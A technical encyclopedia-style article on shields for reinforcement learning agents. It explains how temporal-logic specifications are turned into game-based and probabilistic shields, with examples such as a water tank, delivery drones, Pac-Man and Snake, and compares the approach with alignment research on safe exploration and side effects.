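# Shielding and runtime enforcement for reinforcement learning agents, and their limited exchange with AI alignment research

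## What are shields, safe exploration and side effects?

A shield is a component that sits between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment and lets through only the actions it classes as safe. Engineers compute it from a formal specification of unacceptable behaviour and a model of how the environment responds to actions. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic and automata to prove that systems behave as required. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have described some of the same dangers in different terms. Safe exploration is learning by trying actions without causing unacceptable harm. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task does not require and the stated objective does not penalise.

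### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward, observes the new state, and picks another action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (including a starting state), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent maximises the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less.

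*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as an example. The drone flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings, and its actions are north, east, south and west. Wind from the southwest makes the outcomes uncertain. In cell 4A, beside a building, the action "north" takes the drone to 4B with probability p. With probability 1 − p, the wind carries it northeast into 5B, where it crashes.

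An agent that knows nothing about the wind has to learn about it through exploration, which means choosing actions to gain information. Exploring can also cause damage. If p is 0.9, a drone that tries "north" from 4A ten times during training has about a 65% chance of crashing at least once. A crash in a simulator does no harm, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei noted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that most training happens in simulation. They expected this to change because things like human behaviour are hard to simulate. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even after training, an agent that has stopped exploring and takes the best action it knows may still choose an unsafe one.

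### Temporal logic, safety and liveness

To rule out the crash, someone has to define a crash in a form that a program can check. Shielding research mostly uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of moments. It is built from propositions such as "collision", and a labelling function lists which propositions hold in each raw state. In the drone's grid, 5B has the label "collision" and 4B does not.

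Ordinary logic supplies "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and the like, and LTL adds operators for time: G for "always", X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and U for "until". Three formulas are enough to give the flavour:

- G ¬collision: at every moment, there is no collision.
- F delivered: at some moment, the package is at its destination.
- G(r ∨ X g): at every moment, either r holds now or g holds at the next step.

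*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the last formula and explains it starting from its innermost parts. The formula r depends only on the first moment of the sequence, X g depends only on the second, and G requires "r now or g next" to hold at every moment. If r stands for "the battery is above its reserve" and g for "the drone is landing", the formula requires the drone to be landing one step after the battery runs low.

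*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a drone colliding (G ¬collision). Any run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone making its delivery (F delivered). No finite stretch of behaviour can violate a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. Even a drone that has circled for a week could still make its delivery.

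Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. "Stay in the corridor until you reach the depot" combines not leaving the corridor before the depot (safety) with eventually reaching the depot (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. Adding a deadline to a liveness property makes it a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues count "reach the target within 30 minutes" as safety, because if the drone hasn't reached the target by then, it has definitely violated the requirement.

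Shields typically enforce safety properties, which an agent may be able to satisfy without doing its task. For example, a drone that never takes off satisfies G ¬collision, so in shielded learning the reward has to give it an incentive to fly.

### From supervisory control to shields

Shielding is a form of runtime enforcement, which changes a running system's behaviour to meet a specification. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes enforcement from runtime verification, where a monitor only watches and flags violations, and from runtime adaptation, where a monitor may let a violation happen and then limit the damage. An enforcer acts before a violation happens, and *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) explains that it can suppress an action, replace it or insert another. The definition in *Runtime Enforcement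 of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) adds that the enforcer must pass on unchanged any event that keeps the output safe, and that it cannot take back what it has already released.

Control theorists had a version of this in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, modelled a process as a generator of event sequences and asked when a supervisor could confine it to the legal ones. The supervisor can disable some events but not others, such as a machine breaking down. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) illustrates the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each one-way door admits only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can shut every door but one. It must keep the two animals from being in the same room, ensure they can always return to their starting rooms, and otherwise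 leave them as much freedom as possible. The supervisor they computed needs just two states. If the cat leaves its starting room first, the supervisor closes the doors around the mouse and lets the cat roam; if the mouse leaves first, the supervisor keeps the cat shut in. Ramadge and Wonham called such control "minimally restrictive", which is also a goal of later work on shields.

Computer security researchers developed enforcement separately. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied monitors that stop a program when its next step would break a policy, a class that includes firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems. One of his example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only an automaton with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and refuses every send in the second state. Schneider proved that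 monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and not even all of those, because they observe only the steps taken so far. A monitor can enforce a maximum waiting time for a resource, but it cannot enforce "nobody waits forever", because any wait, however long, may still end.

Stopping the program is a poor remedy when the system has to keep running. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) is aimed at hardware, and its example is a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may be too complicated to verify, but it has only a few critical properties: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never switches from one road to the other without an all-red step between. A shield has to correct a wrong output in the same time step, without knowing what comes next.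 It can't halt the lights, or hold back an output until it sees what follows, as some enforcement methods for software do.

Keeping the lights red for both roads permanently would satisfy all three properties. Bloem and colleagues excluded such solutions by requiring minimum interference as well as correctness, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as it can. If the controller shows green to both roads and no emergency vehicle is near, the shield may turn one light red and leave the other alone. Minimum interference helps preserve qualities of the controller that the specification leaves out, such as good traffic flow.

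Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017, crediting Bloem and colleagues for it. The traffic-light shield guards a design that its makers believe is correct and that errs occasionally, whereas an untrained agent learns by trial and error and so errs constantly. The reinforcement learning shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (pre-shielding), or afterwards, by checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe (post-shielding). Either way, engineers compute the shield before training starts, using the safety specification and a simplified model of the environment, and the agent is free to maximise reward within the limits the shield sets.

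### The same dangers in alignment research

A year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had listed five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended harm from badly designed machine learning systems. Two of them were safe exploration and avoiding negative side effects. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans offices. Safe exploration means that the robot experiments with ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens. If the robot knocks over a vase because the straight path is faster, the damage is a negative side effect.

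The two accidents have different causes. The outlet accident can happen even if the designer wrote exactly the right objective, because the robot doesn't yet know enough about outlets, which more training would teach it. The vase accident happens because the objective is wrong. It rewards clean floors and leaves out vases, so even a robot with unlimited data and perfect learning would break the vase.

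A designer who has thought of the vase can penalise breaking it, or write G ¬broken and compute a shield. But Amodei and colleagues point out that an office holds many different kinds of "vase". The robot might short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. The designer wants something closer to "clean the office, subject to common sense". Amodei and colleagues therefore called for general penalties on changing the environment, which later researchers developed as impact measures.

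Amodei and colleagues came close to describing shielding in their discussion of safe exploration. They observed that common exploration strategies, such as occasionally picking a random action, make no attempt to avoid danger, and that builders of real systems hard-code safeguards instead. For instance, a robot helicopter that comes too near the ground might drop its learned policy and run a fixed sequence to gain height. They thought this kind of hand-written shield was adequate when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but doubted that it could work for an agent running a power grid. One alternative they describe, bounded exploration, uses a model to predict whether an action would take the agent outside a region of states known to be safe, much as a shield does.

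Their doubt about hard-coding seems to apply only partly to computed shields. A shield's designers don't have to work out which innocent-looking action leads to a crash ten steps later, because the computation finds that from the model. They still have to define what counts as a crash, and for the power grid that may be most of the difficulty.

The two groups also set different standards for safety. Amodei and colleagues say exploration goes wrong when its harm outweighs the long-term value of what the agent learns. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying the specification throughout training and use, so the value of what the agent learns cannot justify a violation.

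### Three ways to make learning safer

Könighofer and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into three approaches: shaping the reward, adding a cost constraint, and blocking actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis with two chapters on shielding, covers the same three.

Reward shaping subtracts points for unsafe behaviour. It is easy to do, but it lets the agent trade safety for reward. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points, a shortcut with a 1% risk of collision loses one point on average, and an agent that maximises reward will take the shortcut whenever it gains more than that. The designer has to choose the penalty, and a drone will fly recklessly if it is too small or stay on the ground if it is too large.

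Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm as a cost, separate from reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays within a threshold. OpenAI, quoted by Packt Hub, described the advantage as no longer having to pick trade-offs: "instead, we pick outcomes". However, the constraint usually limits only the average cost. In a small example from *ProSh* (2025) with a threshold of 0.5, the best permitted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5, but individual runs can exceed the threshold. This is acceptable if the cost measures wear on a motor, but may not be if it measures injuries to bystanders.

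Blocking leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the unsafe action from reaching the environment. The replacement may be a default action or the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits this family of methods with hard safety, meaning no violations in theory, but notes that it requires extra knowledge in the form of a model of the dynamics, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor. The families can also be combined. For example, the survey suggests shielding an agent early in training and gradually lifting the shield as the agent learns to respect the constraints by itself.

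All three approaches were available to alignment researchers. In 2019 Ray and colleagues, including the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and released *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments, with the proposal. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* that year gave as the ideal a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Shielded learning had been developed for that purpose two years earlier.

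Alshiekh and colleagues wrote in 2017 that work on safety in reinforcement learning and work on safety in formal methods were "mostly isolated views". Shielding and alignment research were similarly isolated. Both fields asked how an agent can learn without doing damage and how to specify what it must leave alone, but they seldom cited each other. This is odd, because their strengths were complementary. Formal methods offered guarantees against any harm that could be specified, while alignment researchers had thought hard about the harms that people fail to specify.

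## How is a shield computed from a temporal-logic specification?

A shield's formal guarantees come from how it is computed. Alshiekh and colleagues combine an automaton for the specification with one for the environment to form a game between the agent and the environment. They work backwards from the losing positions to find every position from which the agent can always avoid losing. The shield then allows only actions that keep the agent within those positions. Their running example is a hot water tank, which is small enough to work through by hand.

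### The water tank

The tank holds 100 litres, and every second the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second and a closed one lets in nothing. Between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out either way. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way unknown in advance, so the agent has to learn which levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

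In LTL, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies", the requirements are:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third formula means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps, or three seconds in total. The fourth applies the same rule to opening. The specification does not constrain energy, which the reward covers.

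### From formula to game

The first automaton is a safety automaton derived from the formula. It is a finite machine that reads one observation and one action per step and updates its state. Some of its states count as safe, and a run satisfies the specification if the automaton never leaves them. For the tank, the automaton tracks whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds or longer. Switching the valve too early moves the automaton into an error state.

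Every LTL safety property has such an automaton, but its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to Alechina and Logan's university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*. For example, 2^(2^n) exceeds four billion at n = 5. The automaton for the tank's formula is far smaller than that bound.

The second automaton is the environment model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It reads the same observations and actions. It must accept every sequence the real environment can produce, and it may also accept sequences that never happen. For the tank, the labelling function reports only whether the level is below 1 litre, between 1 and 99, or above 99. The tank's abstraction contains no probabilities and no heater. It needs to express only that the level changes by 0 to +2 litres per second while the valve is open, and by −1 to 0 while it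 is closed.

The product game runs the two automata side by side. Let Q be the states of the specification automaton and F its safe states, and let Q_M and F_M be the same for the abstraction. L is the set of labels and A the set of actions. The game then has these parts:

- Its states are the pairs (q, m) in Q × Q_M, and it starts from the pair of initial states.
- In each round the environment picks a label l from L and the agent picks an action a from A.
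- Both automata read the pair (l, a) and move, which gives the next state δ((q, m), l, a).
- The safe states are (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

The agent wins if the play stays in safe states forever. A state is safe if the specification still holds in it, or if the environment has already done something that the abstraction rules out. In the second case, the agent wins whatever happens next. Alshiekh and colleagues reason that a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice". As a result, the shield permits every action after one "impossible" observation, which matters a good deal if the model is wrong.

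For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all failures into one error state and all cases where the tank departs from its model into one "paradise" state, which leaves a game with 602 states. This matches six valve situations (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds) times 100 water levels, plus the two merged states.

### Working backwards from failure

The next step is to find the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts with the set of unsafe states. In each round, it adds every state in which, for every action the agent could take, the environment has a response that leads into the set. It stops when a round adds nothing, and the states outside the set form W. Its running time is linear in the size of the game.

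Alechina and Logan solve a game with three states by hand. States 0 and 1 are safe and state 2 is not, and the agent can "stay" or "go". In state 1, the environment can force a move to state 2 whichever action the agent picks, so the agent cannot guarantee safety from there. In state 0, the agent can remain by choosing "stay". The winning region is therefore {0}, and "stay" is the only action a shield would allow.

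The same method applies to the delivery drone from the previous section if the wind is treated as an opponent rather than as random. In the part of the model that Könighofer and colleagues draw, the drone can fly north or east from cell 4A, and the wind can blow it into the building at 5B either way. The first round therefore marks 4A as dangerous, even if such a gust is rare. Later rounds mark the cells from which the wind can force a crash in two moves, then three.

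Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second. If 2 litres flow in and none flow out, the level reaches 100, and the agent cannot prevent this. The first round therefore adds levels 98 and 99 with one compulsory second left. The second round adds levels 96 to 99 with two compulsory seconds left, because another 2 litres could raise any of those to 98 or above.

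The highest level at which the shield lets the agent open the valve is 93. The valve must then stay open for three seconds, each adding up to 2 litres, so the level rises at worst to 95, 97 and then 99, the highest legal level. At that point the agent may close the valve again. Opening at 94 could lead to 96 with two compulsory seconds left, enough to reach 100, so the shield forbids it. The agent can still stay safe at 94 by leaving a closed valve closed.

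At the low end, three seconds with the valve closed can lower the level by 3 litres, so the agent may not close an open valve until the level is at least 4. Counting in whole litres, only nine combinations of level and valve situation are losing. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise report that all but a few states of the game are winning.

The computation derives the limits 93 and 4, which are not in the specification, from the flow rates and the three-second rule. An engineer could have worked out both limits by hand for a tank, but the computation would also find limits for a system where nobody could do so on paper.

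### Pre-shields and post-shields

All that remains is to read off the actions. When the game is in state g and the current label is l, a pre-shield outputs the set

λ(g, l) = {a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

These are all the actions that keep the game in the winning region. A post-shield receives the agent's chosen action a as well and outputs a single action:

- a itself, if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W;
- otherwise a fixed replacement a′ for which δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W.

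Either shield then updates its own state using the action that the environment received, so it has a memory. The tank's shield, for example, must track the time since the valve last moved, which cannot be determined from the water level alone.

The definition leaves the choice of a′ open. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) suggest a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action the agent values most. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if every listed action is unsafe.

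With pre-shielding, the agent makes the final decision, but its learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training and follows a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, the agent may receive a reward for an action it did not choose, which complicates learning.

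### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields are correct, meaning that every run the agent, the shield and the environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the agent always has at least one permitted action.

The game starts in the winning region. Every state in that region has an action that leads to another winning state, because the backward computation removed the states without one. The shield permits only such actions. As long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the play therefore stays in the winning region, the agent always has a permitted action, and the specification automaton never reaches its error state.

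This argument holds regardless of how, or how well, the agent learns, provided that the abstraction covers everything the environment can do and the labels are correct. The starting state must also lie in the winning region. Otherwise, no shield exists for that specification, and Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements if possible.

The second guarantee is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only when it must. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues take any blocked action and construct an environment in which blocking it is necessary. This environment is consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, and it gives positive probability to every finite sequence that the abstraction allows. Because the shield blocked the action, the environment player can force a violation after it, so in the constructed environment a violation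 can occur whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield based only on the abstraction can't rule out this environment, so it has to block the action.

The shield therefore interferes as little as the abstraction allows, and a cruder abstraction makes it block more actions. Suppose the real tank always loses 1 litre per second when it is nearly full. Opening the valve at 95 litres would then be harmless, since the level could rise by at most 3 litres in three seconds. A shield computed from the looser flow rates would still forbid it.

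### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks. Most of the agents used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The estimates come from a table or, for larger problems, a neural network (a deep Q-network).

| Task | What the shield enforced | Learner | Time to compute the shield | Outcome with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
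| 9×9 grid with four bombs | No crashes; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Q-learning with a table | 2 seconds | No violations; faster learning |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | Q-learning with a table | 0.6 seconds | No violations; faster learning |
| Driving around a block | No crashes into walls | Deep Q-network | 2 seconds | No crashes; faster learning |
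| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface early without divers | Deep Q-network | Not given | No violations; similar score |
| Water tank | The four formulas above | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | Under 1 second | Optimal policy reached much sooner |

In the grid worlds, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In the 9×9 grid, all the agents reached the maximum reward except an unshielded one that received a large penalty for each unsafe action. The only agent to find the best path in the 15×9 grid submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it. Rankings speed up learning because the agent can learn about up to four actions from one step.

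The car moved 3 pixels per step through a 480-by-480-pixel image. Its shield received only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. That was enough to prevent every crash, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

The absence of violations follows from the proof whenever the model is right, and an accurate model was easy to get in these tests. The abstractions of the grid worlds were exact. In *Seaquest*, the agent had to learn from the pixels on the screen, while the shield took the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need sensors for that, and sensors can be wrong. It is more informative that the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in these tasks, and usually learned faster, even though the shield restricted what they could try.

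### A drone with an adversary

In a harder demonstration from their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues have an agent fly a drone through a grid world to deliver packages. It must avoid both the buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone flies. The agent earns a reward for reaching the target and receives a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for every step. Könighofer and colleagues trained the agent with and without a pre-shield and averaged five runs of each.

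The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and ended with a similar reward, but it had many collisions while learning. The shielded agent had none and learned the task in a fraction of the time. Könighofer and colleagues attribute this to the shield handling the hard part of the task, which is dodging the other drone.

Pranger and Könighofer found a larger gap in a similar test. Their agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent on a fixed patrol route. The shield again assumed worst-case behavior from the opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training.

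Assuming the worst makes a shield more restrictive, because it blocks an action that is unsafe only in a one-in-a-million gust of wind, just as it would if such gusts were common. In some environments no action is safe against every possible response, so a useful shield has to take probabilities into account.

### Getting something done as well

Könighofer and colleagues point out that a safety shield can keep delivery possible, although it does not make the drone deliver anything. If the shield stops the drone from draining its battery too far from the destination, the drone can always still get there, and it eventually will if it keeps trying random actions now and then.

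*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into the specification. GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a fragment of LTL in which every specification has the form "if the environment keeps these assumptions, the system keeps these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees can each include starting conditions, rules for every step (G), and goals that must come true again and again (GF, "always eventually"). This restriction reduces synthesis time from doubly exponential for full LTL to polynomial.

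The winning region of a GR(1) game excludes states from which a goal can no longer be reached, such as those in a loop with no exit. A shield that keeps the agent in this region therefore keeps every goal reachable. But as Georgescu and colleagues state, the shield doesn't force the agent to reach the goals, and the agent could still put them off indefinitely.

The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and stay off after methane, which could explode. These two guarantees conflict if high water and methane occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do. Adding the goal that high water always eventually clears makes the specification impossible to satisfy, because methane could persist forever and keep the pump off. The specification becomes satisfiable again if it also assumes that there will always eventually be two consecutive steps without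 methane, which is long enough to pump the water out. The synthesis tool thus exposes an assumption that a designer might have made without noticing.

Georgescu and colleagues also monitor the specification's assumptions while the agent runs, and repair the specification when an assumption fails. If methane and high water do occur together, a logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened, and a synthesis tool checks whether the system can still keep its guarantees. If it can't, the tool produces a strategy the environment could use to break them, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees as little as it can. In the mine, the pump now has to run after high water only if there is no methane. The tool then computes a new shield.

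The agents trained in a mine where the original assumption held and were tested in one where it didn't, with ten training runs per method. With the adaptive shield, the agent satisfied the repaired guarantees in every test. With a fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees, it succeeded throughout training but failed every test. Two constrained reinforcement learning methods also did well in training, then failed 99% of the time in testing. A fixed controller computed from the repaired specification passed every test too, but its running costs averaged 1,018 points, compared with 765 for the adaptively shielded agent.

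In *Seaquest*, Georgescu and colleagues made the oxygen run out twice as fast once it fell to 48 of its 64 units. With the adaptive shield, the oxygen never ran out, but the repair dropped the goals of rescuing divers at two of the depths. The agent's average score was 59, down from 225 in training. The constrained methods scored about 20 under the same faster depletion. The measure of success covered only the oxygen, because the shield can't enforce rescues.

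For every new application, someone must also decide which guarantee to weaken, because logic alone does not determine the choice. In the mine, either guarantee could have been weakened, and Georgescu and colleagues kept the methane rule because an explosion is worse than a flood.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, also enforce liveness. This is harder to do with little interference, because a safety shield can wait until the last moment at which it can still prevent a violation, but a liveness property has no such moment. Liveness games also take longer to solve. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) gives the solving time as O(m + n) for a safety game with m states and n edges, and O(m·n) for a game in which the agent must return to a target again and again. With 1,000 states and 10,000 edges, that is roughly 11,000 steps versus 10 million.

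The shield of Anand and colleagues adjusts a trained policy's action probabilities. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For actions that lead towards a goal, it counts how often the agent has passed up the opportunity, multiplies the count by an enforcement parameter γ, and adds the result to the action's probability. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a drone heads for its charger with probability 0.1 and keeps working with probability 0.9, and γ is 0.1. After it has passed up the charger five times, the weights are 0.6 and 0.9, so the probability of charging is 40%. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a threshold or below. With a threshold of 0.05, charging becomes certain after 170 missed opportunities, or after 34 if γ is 0.5. An operator can raise γ during flight, for example when the battery is low.

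In 383 randomly generated grid worlds, robots with this shield visited their target regions far more often than robots with a randomly perturbed policy, while earning a similar average reward. Anand and colleagues could not compare it with the closest existing shields because their software was not accessible. In *LunarLander*, a standard simulation, the shield steered the lander to the landing pad, although the policy had learned to land safely but not necessarily on the pad.

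### Specifications that change at run time

A robot that explores an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each discovery changes what it has to avoid. Anand and colleagues can add new goals to a running shield by combining the stored constraints for each goal. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, do something similar for safety. (Both papers use "post-shielding" to mean shielding an agent after training, which differs from the usage here.)

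Corsi and colleagues divide the area around the robot into cells, any of which might contain an obstacle. A 20 by 20 grid has 2^400 possible arrangements, too many to compute a shield for each in advance. They instead compute 400 shields, one for each cell, on the assumption that only that cell is blocked. When the robot's sensors detect several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the matching shields allow.

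Combining the separate shields can still leave the robot with no safe action. For example, in a narrow gap between two obstacles, the robot may be able to avoid the left one only by turning right and the right one only by turning left. Each shield on its own would allow the robot into the gap, but no action there satisfies both. The program therefore runs the backward computation again to remove such dead ends. This second run takes less computation than starting afresh because the separate shields have already ruled out many actions.

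The robot also has to be safe from obstacles that it hasn't detected yet, so Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the visible area as unsafe. If the new shield has no safe action for the robot's current position, the old shield stays in force until a later one has a safe action. They prove that this keeps the robot safe as long as the obstacles do not move.

Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Updating them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch. But the robot's model advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so a real robot would often have to wait for its shield to update. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, though it stayed safe.

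## What can a shield guarantee when outcomes are random?

A shield cannot rule out every risk, because sensors and motors occasionally fail and another drone may fly erratically. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a model without sensor failures is too optimistic, but one in which sensors always fail is too pessimistic to yield a useful shield. Designers of probabilistic shields therefore use an MDP that gives each failure a probability, and they limit the agent's chance of reaching a bad state.

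The limit on risk usually covers a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. If a drone has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, it will almost certainly fail eventually, so a limit over unlimited time would rule out nearly every action. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

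### The lowest achievable risk

Probabilistic model checking is a family of algorithms that compute how likely a model is to satisfy a temporal-logic property, at best or at worst. A shield needs m(s, h), the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within h steps of state s, assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can. The algorithm builds it up one step at a time:

- m(s, h) = 1 if s is a bad state.
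- m(s, 0) = 0 if s is not a bad state.
- Otherwise, m(s, h) is the smallest value of r(s, a, h) over all actions a, where r(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′, h − 1).

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over every possible next state. r(s, a, h) is the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield treats an action as safe if this risk is at most a threshold ε. The winning region now consists of the states with at least one safe action. Computing time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps.

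With p = 0.9, the delivery drone in cell 4A hits the building at 5B with probability 0.1 if it flies north, and is certain to hit a building if it flies east, regardless of the wind. If those are the only two actions, m(4A, 1) = 0.1. Over two steps, the risk of flying north is 0.1 + 0.9 · m(4B, 1), which is the chance of crashing on the first step plus the chance of surviving it and then crashing from 4B.

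The worst-case game forbade every action that might lead to 4A. A probabilistic shield instead multiplies the risk in 4A by the chance of getting there. If an action has a 1% chance of leading to 4A, the possible crash one step later adds only 0.001 to that action's risk.

However, the agent can now leave the winning region even if the shield allowed all its actions. An action that counts as safe at ε = 0.05 may have a 5% chance of leading to a state where a crash is unavoidable. Designers therefore need a fallback for these states, such as braking, landing or allowing only the least risky action.

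### The first probabilistic shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative threshold, because a fixed one can block every action in a state where all of them are risky. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action, where δ is a setting between 0 and 1, so it always allows the safest action. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5, if the safest action has a 10% risk, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 20%.

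Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes. Safety depends on where the player and the ghosts are, but not on which dots remain, so they left the dots out of the model. This cut the model of one maze from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. That was still too many to check at once, so they checked the model in small pieces, one ghost at a time, looking ten steps ahead.

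| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17×10 | 3 | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% | 1 hour |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% | 5.5 hours |

These results come from the 300 training games. Three or four ghosts can surround the player, and looking ten steps ahead is not enough to prevent this for long. In the largest maze, the shielded player never won, but it often escaped long enough to score much better. In a second test, a forklift had to avoid other vehicles in a warehouse. Its success rate rose from 16% without a shield to 31%, 59% and 71% with shields at the two, four and eight crossings nearest the exit.

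*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids the hours of preparation by computing the risks during play. In its version of the game *Snake*, two snakes race through corridors to eat apples, and a snake that crashes loses. A snake chooses its direction only at corners and crossings, so the program uses the time in each corridor to calculate the risks of the next choice. If the opponent turns before then, the program can update the risks.

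With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded snake lost no games to collisions during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for an unshielded snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon and averaged more than ten seconds at close to 30 steps. That would be too slow for *Snake*, though perhaps not for a factory robot whose tasks take minutes.

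### A drone in the wind

Könighofer and colleagues used fixed thresholds in the second demonstration of their 2025 article. The delivery drone again has to avoid buildings, but each cell now has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. They trained one agent without a shield and others with pre-shields that looked 20 steps ahead, with ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

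The unshielded drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings where it ran a relatively high risk of hitting one. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With ε at 0, it flew around them, which lowered its final reward.

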